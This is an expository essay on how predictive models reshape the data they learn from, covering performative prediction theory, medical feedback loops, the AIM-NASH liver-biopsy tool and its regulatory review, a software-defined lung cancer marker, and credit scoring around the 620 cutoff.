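The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times as much, measured by the "earth mover's distance" (the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into another). The curvature γ (gamma) is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a larger γ means that the data determine the best parameters more precisely. The smoothness β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below one. In the hospital example, it shrinks to a fifth each round, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. If γ is small, the stable and optimal models can be further apart.

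When people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never produce stable forecasts. To put one of Perdomo and colleagues' toy examples in medical terms, suppose doctors treat everyone if the forecast risk of death is at least 50% and no one otherwise, and that all treated patients survive and all untreated patients die. A model trained on untreated patients forecasts certain death, so everyone gets treatment and lives. Retrained on the survivors, it forecasts no deaths, so nobody gets treatment and everyone dies, and the forecasts keep alternating forever with each retraining.

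Later theory gives more reason for optimism about strong responses. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) assumes that the target has at least a small part that the model can't influence, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. It proves that retraining with suitable regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters, then converges to the direction of that part. The result depends on such a part existing, which would be hard to confirm from data the model has already affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the developer's sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population acts in ways that make them wrong. The model would then look accurate during development but fail in wider use.

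The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that the world responds to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. This doesn't describe people like Vicente and Matute's participants well, since they kept making the same errors as an AI after it was switched off. Some later versions of the theory drop this assumption.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a decision changes.

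| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to be classified | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it and disappear from its training data |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | The recorded information about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
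| Outcome | The event the model predicts | A borrower with a high predicted risk gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol |

The sepsis warning and the withdrawn treatment are examples of the outcome loop. The model loop resembles the appendicitis study that included only children who had had surgery. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment only from people they approve. Several loops can operate at once, and Pagan and colleagues say lending can involve all five.

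Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder, while others will only train for the test. Both groups' scores may rise equally, but only the first group will be better prepared, which is what the college cares about. Pagan and colleagues call both reactions adversarial because the applicants are deliberately trying to get a better decision.

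An outcome loop closes only when someone uses the altered outcomes again, for example to retrain or test the model. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and listed only one under this loop. A later version of the review, in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), covers 27 papers and lists three under it. Many of these papers are about fairness, so the count probably understates how much medical researchers have thought about the problem.

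Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but each recommendation gave the platform accurate new information about a user, and the bias eventually disappeared.

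### Models that stay accurate while they harm patients

Hospitals that monitor a model after introducing it usually track its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can miss harm even in a very simple setting.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped and continues to treat those it doesn't help.

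Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without it. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the survival gap between the two groups is now wider and the model predicts lower survival for the group that loses treatment.

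The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the feature each have two possible values. The old policy must have treated either everyone or no one, while the new one treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold. The mix of patients must stay the same, and neither outcome can be certain in either group. Under these conditions, if the predicted outcome is good and treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC will not fall after deployment. A hospital that used to treat everyone harms the group from which it now withholds a helpful treatment, whereas the same policy benefits the newly treated group if the hospital used to treat no one.

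Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case, leaving aside cases where outcomes don't change.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
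| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rise in AUC indicates harm in half of the rows. The conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so even an excellent validation study wouldn't rule out harm. In numerical experiments using values that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider reasonable, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

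They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Such a model either didn't change who got treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. Hospitals would normally take steady calibration as a sign of success.

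A calibration check would have detected a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But survival could also have dropped for an unrelated reason. The simple pattern in the table may not hold for real models, which use many features, or for hospitals that already treated some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

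Their argument affects how to read results from real hospitals. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, found that it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low figure like this could partly reflect alerts that prevented the illness. But for the model to have really caught two-thirds of the cases, doctors would have had to prevent sepsis in three of every four patients it correctly flagged.

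### Retraining on affected records

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare, although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. Researchers later used two simulations to estimate what effects these loops might have.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the stays ended in death. They trained models to predict death and then repeatedly updated them. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, and a simulated doctor trusted the prediction, they changed the record to a death. They did not change the records of patients whose deaths the model failed to predict, reasoning that those patients would die even with treatment.

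One model was initially set to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. As it was updated, its false alarm rate kept climbing while its AUC stayed about the same. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed, but the cutoff between "will live" and "will die" moved.

In another comparison, models retrained every year on new records did better than one that was not updated after 1997 when the records were clean, but worse when there was a feedback loop. Earlier work had recommended retraining on only the most recent year to keep up with changes in hospital practice. With the feedback loop, this was among the worst options because it discarded the records from before the loop began. False alarms increased more slowly when doctors trusted the model less.

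Adam and colleagues call this simulation a worst-case analysis. If doctors trusted every prediction and every false alarm killed the patient, deaths in the first batch would rise from about 10% to 28%, which a hospital would presumably notice. The simulation is therefore better evidence of which measures would fail to detect the problem than of how large the problem is likely to be.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a larger simulation by Vaid and colleagues, which used 130,000 critical care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury. A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. One introduced after a kidney injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were introduced together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

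Even if a team builds its model from records that its own software never touched, the model might still learn from outcomes that somebody else's software changed. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. To guard against it, a hospital would need to record which patients' care each model had influenced, as Vaid and colleagues recommend.

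Retraining often helps when a model hasn't influenced the records. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency department data from 2018 to 2023, which included the pandemic. The model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months, so refusing to retrain would also have a downside.

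### Evidence from deployed systems

The figures for the damage done by retraining all come from simulations, as do Ansari and colleagues' figures for misleading accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result mathematically and support it with numerical experiments. These studies show that the effects can happen and in which direction, but the size of the effects depends on assumptions about how often doctors act and how well treatment works.

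The evidence from systems in use is much weaker. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts death after surgery as a hospital began using it. Doctors recorded some interventions based on its output, and its AUC was modestly lower than in the original study. A self-defeating prediction would produce such a drop. But the original study had included outpatients as well as inpatients, and its patients differed from the later ones in other ways too, so the drop may have had nothing to do with the interventions.

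To separate the explanations, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the prediction, which ordinary records don't contain. They can do this by withholding some predictions at random or by comparing patients just above and below the treatment threshold, but both approaches need planning.

In Scotland, family doctors can see and act on the SPARRA score, which predicts who will need emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists the effect of their actions on the data as a practical difficulty in replacing version 3 of the score with version 4. If the doctors prevent many of the admissions that version 3 predicts, a version trained on the resulting records will rate those patients as low risk. Once it replaces version 3, the doctors may stop giving them the help that kept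 them out of hospital.

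## Have AI tools begun to define disease categories?

Clinical trials for a liver disease called MASH now have something close to the clinic's third-year rule, which made the scan reader's score the definition of the disease. In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency, Europe's drug regulator, announced that it would accept evidence from AIM-NASH, a tool that scores liver biopsies, as scientifically valid (*EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*). The American regulator, the FDA (2025), qualified the same tool in December. Its maker, PathAI of Boston, also calls it AIM-MASH.

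In MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, formerly NASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring in people who don't drink much alcohol. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reports that 1.5% to 6.5% of American adults have the disease. MASH can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death, but usually only after years. Drug trials therefore look for earlier changes in small samples of liver tissue, which pathologists score on four features.

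| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in the liver cells | 0 to 3 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0 to 3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0 to 2 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring, from none to cirrhosis | 0 to 4 |

The first three add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, including at least one point for each feature, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. A patient counts as a success if the MASH resolves, meaning no ballooning and at most one point of inflammation, or if fibrosis improves by at least one stage. Usually, the other measure must also not get worse.

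Researchers had begun to use these numbers to define the disease before anyone used AI. According to *A data-driven approach to decode metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, the designers of the activity score said explicitly that it should not define a diagnosis, but researchers often treat a score of 4 or more as a diagnosis.

Regulators wanted a better way to score biopsies because pathologists often disagree. The European Medicines Agency's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) reports that two pathologists gave a biopsy the same score 70% of the time for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Random disagreement can hide a drug's effect. Suppose 40 of 100 treated patients really improve, compared with 20 of 100 on placebo. If pathologists misjudge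 one patient in five at random, they will report 44 and 32 improvements, and the difference will shrink from 20 to 12.

### How the tool learned from pathologists

PathAI built the tool in two stages. Pathologists first marked features such as fat, ballooned cells and scar tissue on biopsy images, and neural networks learned to find these features. The agency counts 116,346 such annotations by 76 pathologists, while Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, count 103,579 by 59. A second set of networks then learned to turn the pattern of features into scores, using scores ten pathologists had given whole slides.

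The second stage corrected for each pathologist's scoring habits. If one of the ten tended to score ballooning higher than the others, the model estimated that tendency during training and left it out when scoring new biopsies. The European Medicines Agency calls the result an unbiased estimate, but it can be unbiased only relative to these ten pathologists. If all ten scored ballooning too high, the correction would not detect or remove the error.

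PathAI's own pathologists also inspected the networks' output on the training slides and collected "correction" annotations where they thought it was wrong. Part of the training data therefore came from correcting earlier versions of the tool. This is a sensible way to fix visible mistakes, but it does less to fix mistakes that look plausible to the people checking.

How well a tool scores on ballooning depends on whose concept of ballooning it has learned. To test the coloured overlays that show pathologists what the tool has found, PathAI asked three liver pathologists to examine 160 small image areas for each feature. At least one of them saw ballooning in 118 areas, but all three saw it in only 65 of those. Two judged that the overlay had found enough of the ballooned cells in 96% and 94% of cases, but the third judged that it had done so in only 72%, and the tool narrowly missed its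 target. PathAI's explanation, which the agency accepted, was that the third pathologist counted a group of cells as ballooned that neither the other two nor the model did.

The only evidence that the third pathologist was wrong is that this person was outnumbered, yet a trial that uses AIM-NASH will generally not count those cells as ballooned. The test may also have slightly favored the tool, because PathAI used the tool's own output to preselect image areas. A pathologist then chose among them without seeing the overlays, but PathAI may have been less likely to preselect areas where the tool had wrongly found nothing.

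### The reference panel

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Two panels of expert liver pathologists supplied the reference standard, and each panel scored about half the slides. Two panel members scored each slide. If they disagreed, a third decided the score without knowing what the disagreement was.

The agency's draft doesn't explicitly state that the panels were blind to the AI's scores, but they probably were. They worked on a different software platform from the one that hosts the tool, and *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes them as an independent group. PathAI chose the panel members partly for their results in earlier work for the company, so they may have shared more of its conventions than outsiders would. This is less of a problem when comparing the tool with the unassisted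 readers, who also came from PathAI's network.

The table shows agreement with the panel as a weighted kappa. This works like the kappa used for the clinic, except that it gives partial credit for near misses, so mistaking stage 3 for stage 2 lowers the kappa less than mistaking stage 3 for stage 0. The last column comes from an additional analysis that combined several unassisted readers' scores into a second human panel.

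| Feature | One unassisted pathologist | AI alone | One pathologist with the AI | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Compared with a single pathologist, the tool gave a clear gain on inflammation and ballooning, the two features people find hardest, and made almost no difference on the others. This is much better evidence than a rise in agreement with assisted labels, like the one Schroeder and colleagues produced with crowdworkers. If the panels were blind, the AI's higher kappa couldn't have come from influencing their judgments.

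However, the tool is meant to replace a panel in trials, so the European Medicines Agency considers the comparison with single pathologists less relevant. A second human panel agreed with the first more closely than the AI-assisted pathologist did on steatosis and fibrosis, and about equally on the other two features. The shortfalls were within the margin the agency had accepted, and one pathologist with software is much cheaper than three pathologists. But on fibrosis, which matters most for who gets into a trial, these figures are no evidence that the AI comes closer to expert consensus than the method it replaces.

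The two regulators describe this evidence differently. In its announcement, the European regulator stresses that one pathologist using the AI varies less than a consensus of three pathologists. The FDA says it based its decision on a more modest finding, that AI-assisted pathologists matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

In an earlier test, the model's kappas had been higher for steatosis (0.74), ballooning (0.70) and inflammation (0.67), but not for fibrosis (0.62). Iyer and colleagues compared the model in that test with a consensus of three pathologists, but compared each pathologist with a consensus of the other two and the model. The model and the pathologists were therefore measured against different standards, and the model's scores helped set the standard for the pathologists. This doesn't inflate the model's own kappas, but it may have raised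 or lowered the pathologists' kappas, depending on how often they agreed with the model.

### Why assisted pathologists agree with each other

Several AI-assisted pathologists scored the same small set of biopsy slides (79 for the first three features and 74 for fibrosis). The European Medicines Agency gives the range of weighted kappas between pairs of pathologists.

| Feature | Pairs without the AI | Pairs with the AI |
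|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Lobular inflammation | −0.05 to 0.47 | 1 |
| Ballooning | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Fibrosis | 0.09 to 0.74 | 0.91 to 1 |

The workflow explains most of this agreement, which could otherwise look like anchoring, with experts who used to disagree almost at random now all deferring to the AI. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the agreed procedure. One pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks at the AI's scores, and accepts them if they are within one point of the pathologist's own. If they differ by two points, the case goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's scores stand.

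So if a pathologist thinks a biopsy shows stage 1 fibrosis and the AI assigns stage 2, the trial records stage 2. Two pathologists who disagree will both sign off on the same number. The procedure would therefore produce a kappa of roughly 1 between them whether the AI was good or bad, provided it was rarely off by two points.

The draft opinion also reports, under the heading "Disagreement with AIM-NASH", one-stage disagreements in 15% to 22% of cases and two-stage disagreements in 0.27% to 1.83%. It doesn't say who disagreed, but it was more likely the assisted pathologists than the reference panel. The tool matched the panel's fibrosis stage in only about 64% of cases, so the panel disagreed with it far more often than these figures allow. The assisted pathologists would probably have given a different score in roughly one case in six but accepted the AI's under the one-point rule. If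 they had recorded their own scores instead, pairs of them could hardly have reached a kappa of 1 on inflammation.

On this reading, the tool's output replaces a pathologist's judgment more often than it changes the pathologist's mind. This would also explain why the AI alone matched the panel about as well as the AI with a pathologist did. The FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation, and they still catch unusable samples, other diseases and gross errors. PathAI's *More signal less noise* reports that fewer than 2% of cases need a second reader.

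There is a good argument for the one-point rule. Pathologists often differ by a point from their own earlier reading of the same slide, so letting them change the AI's score by a point would bring back much of the noise that the tool is supposed to remove. But the one-point difference between stage 1 and stage 2 also decides who may enter a trial, and a one-stage improvement in fibrosis can count as success. If a tool always read one stage too high, both before and after treatment, some of the error would cancel out when researchers measured change, but not when they decided who could enrol.

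### Which patients count as eligible

The European Medicines Agency found that the tool places more patients in fibrosis stages 2 and 3. Assisted pathologists put about nine more of every 100 patients in those stages than unassisted ones did, both among patients the panel had put there and among those it had not. The tool was worse at recognising stage 1 and at ruling out stage 3.

The agency says it is debatable whether this is chance or a lasting property of the tool. One would expect problems with early fibrosis, because fewer than a fifth of the biopsies used to train the fibrosis scoring were stage 0 or 1. In judging whether a patient had stage 0 or 1 fibrosis, assisted pathologists had a kappa of 0.50 with the panel, compared with 0.54 for unassisted ones, and the result missed the agreed margin.

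If this does turn out to be a lasting property, trials using AIM-NASH would test drugs on a slightly milder group of patients under the label "stage 2 or 3". A doctor who later reads biopsies without the tool would put some of the same patients in stage 1, so the label would cover different patients in the trials than in that doctor's practice.

### When the scores change a trial's result

PathAI also used the algorithm, without any pathologist, to rescore biopsies from completed trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the AI's scores showed a statistically significant effect on the main endpoint, but the pathologists' scores did not. In a trial of semaglutide, the AI's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. In an early trial of resmetirom, the effect sizes changed but the conclusion did not. Activity scores fell by at least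 two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo when the AI scored the biopsies, compared with 56% and 26% when the trial's main reader scored them.

Iyer and colleagues rescored a trial of a two-drug combination and found that MASH had resolved in 24% of treated patients, compared with 5% according to the trial's pathologist. The difference from placebo in MASH resolution was not statistically significant with either set of scores.

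A tool with less random error should detect more real drug effects, so these results may be what trials need. But a tool that applies a different definition of ballooning would also give different results, and rescoring alone can't separate the two explanations. The European Medicines Agency was reassured that results moved in both directions. This is evidence against a general bias in favour of drugs, but weaker evidence against a bias in favour of drugs that act on the features the tool scores generously.

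The patients' later health could help settle the matter. Iyer and colleagues found that the tool's scores strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 fibrosis would go without their disease progressing. The scores also predicted this for stage 4, though with weaker statistical support. These results show that the tool measures something that matters to patients, not just the habits of ten pathologists.

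These predictions don't settle where the line between stages should be, because they came from continuous scores, which can take values between the stages, whereas trials use whole stages. A tool could rank patients very well and still put the boundary between stages 1 and 2 in the wrong place. Researchers could test this by following the patients whom the AI and the panel put on different sides of that boundary. If the patients whom only the AI placed in stage 2 fare like other stage 2 patients, the AI was right to include them.

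### Who could supply the next panel?

The European regulators' decision covers only a locked version of the tool, and PathAI may have to apply again if it retrains it. Locking prevents the retraining loops described earlier. But if pathologists change their minds about what ballooning looks like, the tool will keep applying the old criteria. Similarly, a locked classifier trained before pathologists stopped calling some thyroid tumours cancer would have kept labelling them as cancer.

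PathAI has promised to keep checking AIM-NASH against consensus scores from pathologists, with extra cases from the rarest categories, and to investigate any significant shift. Trials used to produce such scores routinely because they needed several pathologists to read every biopsy. A trial that uses AIM-NASH needs only one pathologist, who sees the AI's scores, so somebody now has to pay separately for independent scores.

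The number of suitable people may also shrink. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's errors after it was switched off, at least for some minutes, and a pathologist who has accepted thousands of AIM-NASH scores has had far more exposure than they did. Nobody has shown that liver pathologists pick up an AI's errors in this way. A test comparing their unaided readings before and after they use the tool would be easy to set up now, but it becomes harder as more experts start using the tool without first recording an unaided reading.

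For now, there are still many experts to consult. Elangovan, Akbary and colleagues (2026) surveyed 23 liver specialists and 13 liver pathologists for *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*. Only five of the 13 pathologists had ever used digital pathology or AI to assess liver tissue. About 90% of all respondents thought AI should supplement human review in clinical practice, not replace it.

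The same survey suggests how the AI's version of the categories could spread. It found that 83% of the liver specialists and 85% of the pathologists agreed that AI-based fibrosis readings could serve as the comparator for developing non-invasive tests, such as blood tests and scans. The sample is small, and the authors' affiliations include HistoIndex, a company that develops AI for reading liver biopsies. If developers do use AI readings this way, they will tune the next tests to agree with an AI, including on where it draws the line between stages 1 and 2. A later comparison between such a test and the AI would show good agreement, and readers could easily mistake this for independent confirmation of both.

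### A marker that only software can compute

A pathologist can still look at a liver biopsy and say that AIM-NASH scored it wrongly, but in lung cancer, researchers have proposed a category that nobody could apply by eye. The category concerns datopotamab deruxtecan, a drug that attaches to the protein TROP2 on tumour cells and carries chemotherapy into them.

The marker, TROP2 QCS-NMR, comes from software that measures how strongly each tumour cell stains for TROP2 on its outer membrane and inside, then calculates the membrane's share of the total. A tumour is positive if that share is 0.56 or less in at least 75% of its cells. Positive tumours therefore have a relatively large share of their TROP2 inside their cells, which may mean the cells readily take in the drug.

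Researchers chose this cut-off after TROPION-Lung01, a randomised trial that compared the drug with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy. In that trial, the drug held back the disease for longer than docetaxel in patients with positive tumours but not in those with negative ones. The cut-off has two adjustable numbers, so some pair of values would probably have separated the patients fairly well by chance. Prospective trials, including AVANZAR, were a better test because researchers fixed the definition before they saw the results.

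The software defines this category in the stronger sense, since a tumour is QCS-NMR positive if and only if the software classifies it as positive. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the claim is that positive patients benefit more from the drug, and a randomised trial can show that to be false. Nobody claims that the marker reproduces a pathologist's judgement, so there are no human labels for it to distort.

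The check works only while patients on both sides of the cut-off can still receive either treatment. If doctors give the drug only to positive patients, they will get no new evidence on whether negative patients would have benefited, just as lenders don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. An error in the cut-off could then last indefinitely, so trials should include enough negative patients before the marker becomes a condition of treatment.

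### Records that software helps to write

AIM-NASH and the lung cancer marker have written definitions, and anyone can find out which patients they scored. Software that drafts doctors' notes or proposes diagnosis codes could change disease categories much less visibly. It affects which diagnoses are recorded, even though it doesn't define any disease, and developers often use recorded diagnoses as labels for other models.

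Suppose doctors at a practice used to record chronic kidney disease in 10 of every 100 older patients. The practice then introduces software that suggests the diagnosis whenever something in the conversation or chart points to it, and the figure rises to 14. The records may have improved, because the four extra patients had the disease all along and doctors were too busy to write it down. Or the software may suggest the diagnosis too readily and doctors may approve it without much thought, especially if the practice earns more for sicker patients.

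A model trained on the new records will learn to find 14 patients in either case, and it will score higher for doing so when tested against the same records. A doctor would normally have signed all 14 diagnoses, so a developer could easily take them for independent labels. The practice could tell the two explanations apart by using evidence that didn't come from the software. For kidney disease, repeated blood and urine tests would show whether the four extra patients have reduced kidney function or other signs of damage. Diagnoses that rest mostly on what the patient says, such as depression, have no equivalent laboratory test, so the practice would need some consultations in which the doctor records a diagnosis before the software suggests one.

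## Did credit scores come to define creditworthiness?

Lenders began sorting people by computed scores decades before hospitals did, so credit offers a longer record of what happens to a category once a score for it is widely used. Early scoring software used a simple scorecard, which gives a person points for items such as late payments and the number of credit accounts, then adds them up. Fair, Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, originally printed the points on a card so that staff could do the sum by hand. To build such a score, analysts sort old credit accounts into good and bad, look at what each person's file contained beforehand, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups, as Avery, Bostic and colleagues (1996) describe in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*.

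### From rule books to a score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the American government created, buy mortgages from lenders and sell many of them to investors in bundles. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) traces how they came to use FICO scores. They used to control quality with thick books of rules, and the industry graded loans from A to D. But lenders read the rules differently, and one lender's A-minus looked a lot like another's B. Mortgage brokers, who earned commission, could also edit the credit reports they submitted. They couldn't alter FICO scores, which came from the credit bureaus, the firms that keep people's borrowing records.

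In July 1995, Freddie Mac sent its lenders instructions for using credit scores, described in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011). A basic review was enough for borrowers who scored above 660. Lenders had to examine the whole credit history of borrowers who scored between 620 and 660, and do so in particular detail for those below 620. Fannie Mae adopted similar thresholds, and neither company made 620 a minimum score.

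There was good evidence for treating low scores as a warning. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. Loans to borrowers below 620 typically made up about 1% of a portfolio, according to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, while Fannie Mae attributed about half of all defaults to loans with particularly low scores.

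The scores started out as a guide to how carefully someone should read an application, but they soon became categories. Poon describes how lenders, investors and regulators came to treat 660 as the boundary of "prime" lending, so that anyone who served people below it was by default a "subprime" lender. Freddie Mac had meant the line to be soft, since other strengths in an application could make up for a low score. Standard & Poor's, which rates bundles of mortgages for investors, adopted similar guidelines and pressed makers of lending software to include FICO scores. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and 30% of the others had a credit score in their data files, and by 2003 virtually all of them did.

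Creditworthiness had traditionally been a judgement about a person, close to what lenders called character. Poon found that a Freddie Mac report to a Senate subcommittee explicitly equated creditworthiness with the FICO score. But the score only ranks people by their chance of having some credit trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. It ignores income and savings, and a rich person who has never borrowed has no score.

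FICO scores defined creditworthiness only in the weaker sense. A loan officer could still believe that an applicant with a score of 600 was reliable, and the applicant could prove the officer right by repaying. Scores came closer to defining "prime" in the stronger sense, because investors who would never meet the borrowers needed a category that everyone applied the same way. Even so, people didn't use the words consistently, since "subprime" also referred to a type of loan, and many people who qualified for prime loans took out subprime ones.

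### Loans just above and below 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the credit score cutoff of 620 to study whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but Keys and colleagues argued that investors were more willing to buy loans made to borrowers above 620. A lender would then have less reason to check things the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's income was likely to last.

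Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among borrowers who gave little or no proof of income, there were about twice as many loans just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, by roughly half a percentage point to one point, when the average default rate was 5%, even though they should have been very slightly safer. Among fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, and default rates on either side of that score didn't differ significantly. This fits their explanation, because a lender has less left to discover about someone who has documented everything.

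Bubb and Kaufman object that a sample of only sold loans can't show whether lenders sold a larger share of the loans above 620. In their data, which also included loans the lenders had kept, loan numbers and defaults jumped at both 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. They think lenders were following Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidance to look harder at low scores. Suppose a lender investigates 100 applicants with a score of 619 and lends to the 50 who pass, and two of them default. It lends to all 100 applicants with a score of 621 without investigating, and five default. The default rate is 4% below 620 and 5% above it, whether or not the lender plans to sell the loans.

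Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one supplying loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in one of their main samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that the jumps continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and kept loans and defended the narrower claim that selling loans affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman's argument about 620 seems stronger to me, though selling loans may still have made lenders careless in other ways.

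Both sides of the dispute over the cause accept that lenders looked less closely at people just above 620, and both find more defaults there. Among people who got these loans, someone with a score of 621 was therefore a slightly worse risk than someone with 619. This could happen even if loan officers didn't believe the score, because the score also determined whose applications they read carefully. A bank that wanted to test the score against its officers' independent judgement would have found little of that judgement on file for applicants above 620.

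### Nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. It lends to the 600 people whose scores are above its cut-off and rejects the other 400. Of the 600, 570 repay and 30 default, so the score correctly predicted repayment for 95% of the people who got loans. Nobody finds out whether the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being tested also determine which cases get a label (here, "repaid" or "defaulted").

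| Share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted | Correct rejections | Accuracy the lender measures | Accuracy across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 of 400 | 95% | 81% |
| 20% | 80 of 400 | 95% | 65% |
| 5% | 20 of 400 | 95% | 59% |

In the last row, the rejected applicants are exactly as safe as the approved ones, so the cut-off doesn't separate safe applicants from risky ones, yet the lender still measures 95% accuracy. Given only these totals, the true accuracy could be anything from 57% to 97%.

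If the lender's records show that defaults among approved borrowers fall steadily as scores rise, the score can at least rank those borrowers by risk, and the trend probably continues for some way below the cut-off. But the loans around 620 show that a trend can break at a cut-off, because lenders treat people on either side of it differently.

### Reject inference

Lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. A common one is to assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. Suppose loan officers interview 100 people with nearly identical files and lend to 60 of them, and six default. The lender would then estimate that four of the 40 rejected applicants would have defaulted too. But if the officers learned something useful in the interviews, the real number might be 12. The assumption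 is safe only if the officers' judgement added no useful information to the files, and lenders can't tell from the files whether it did.

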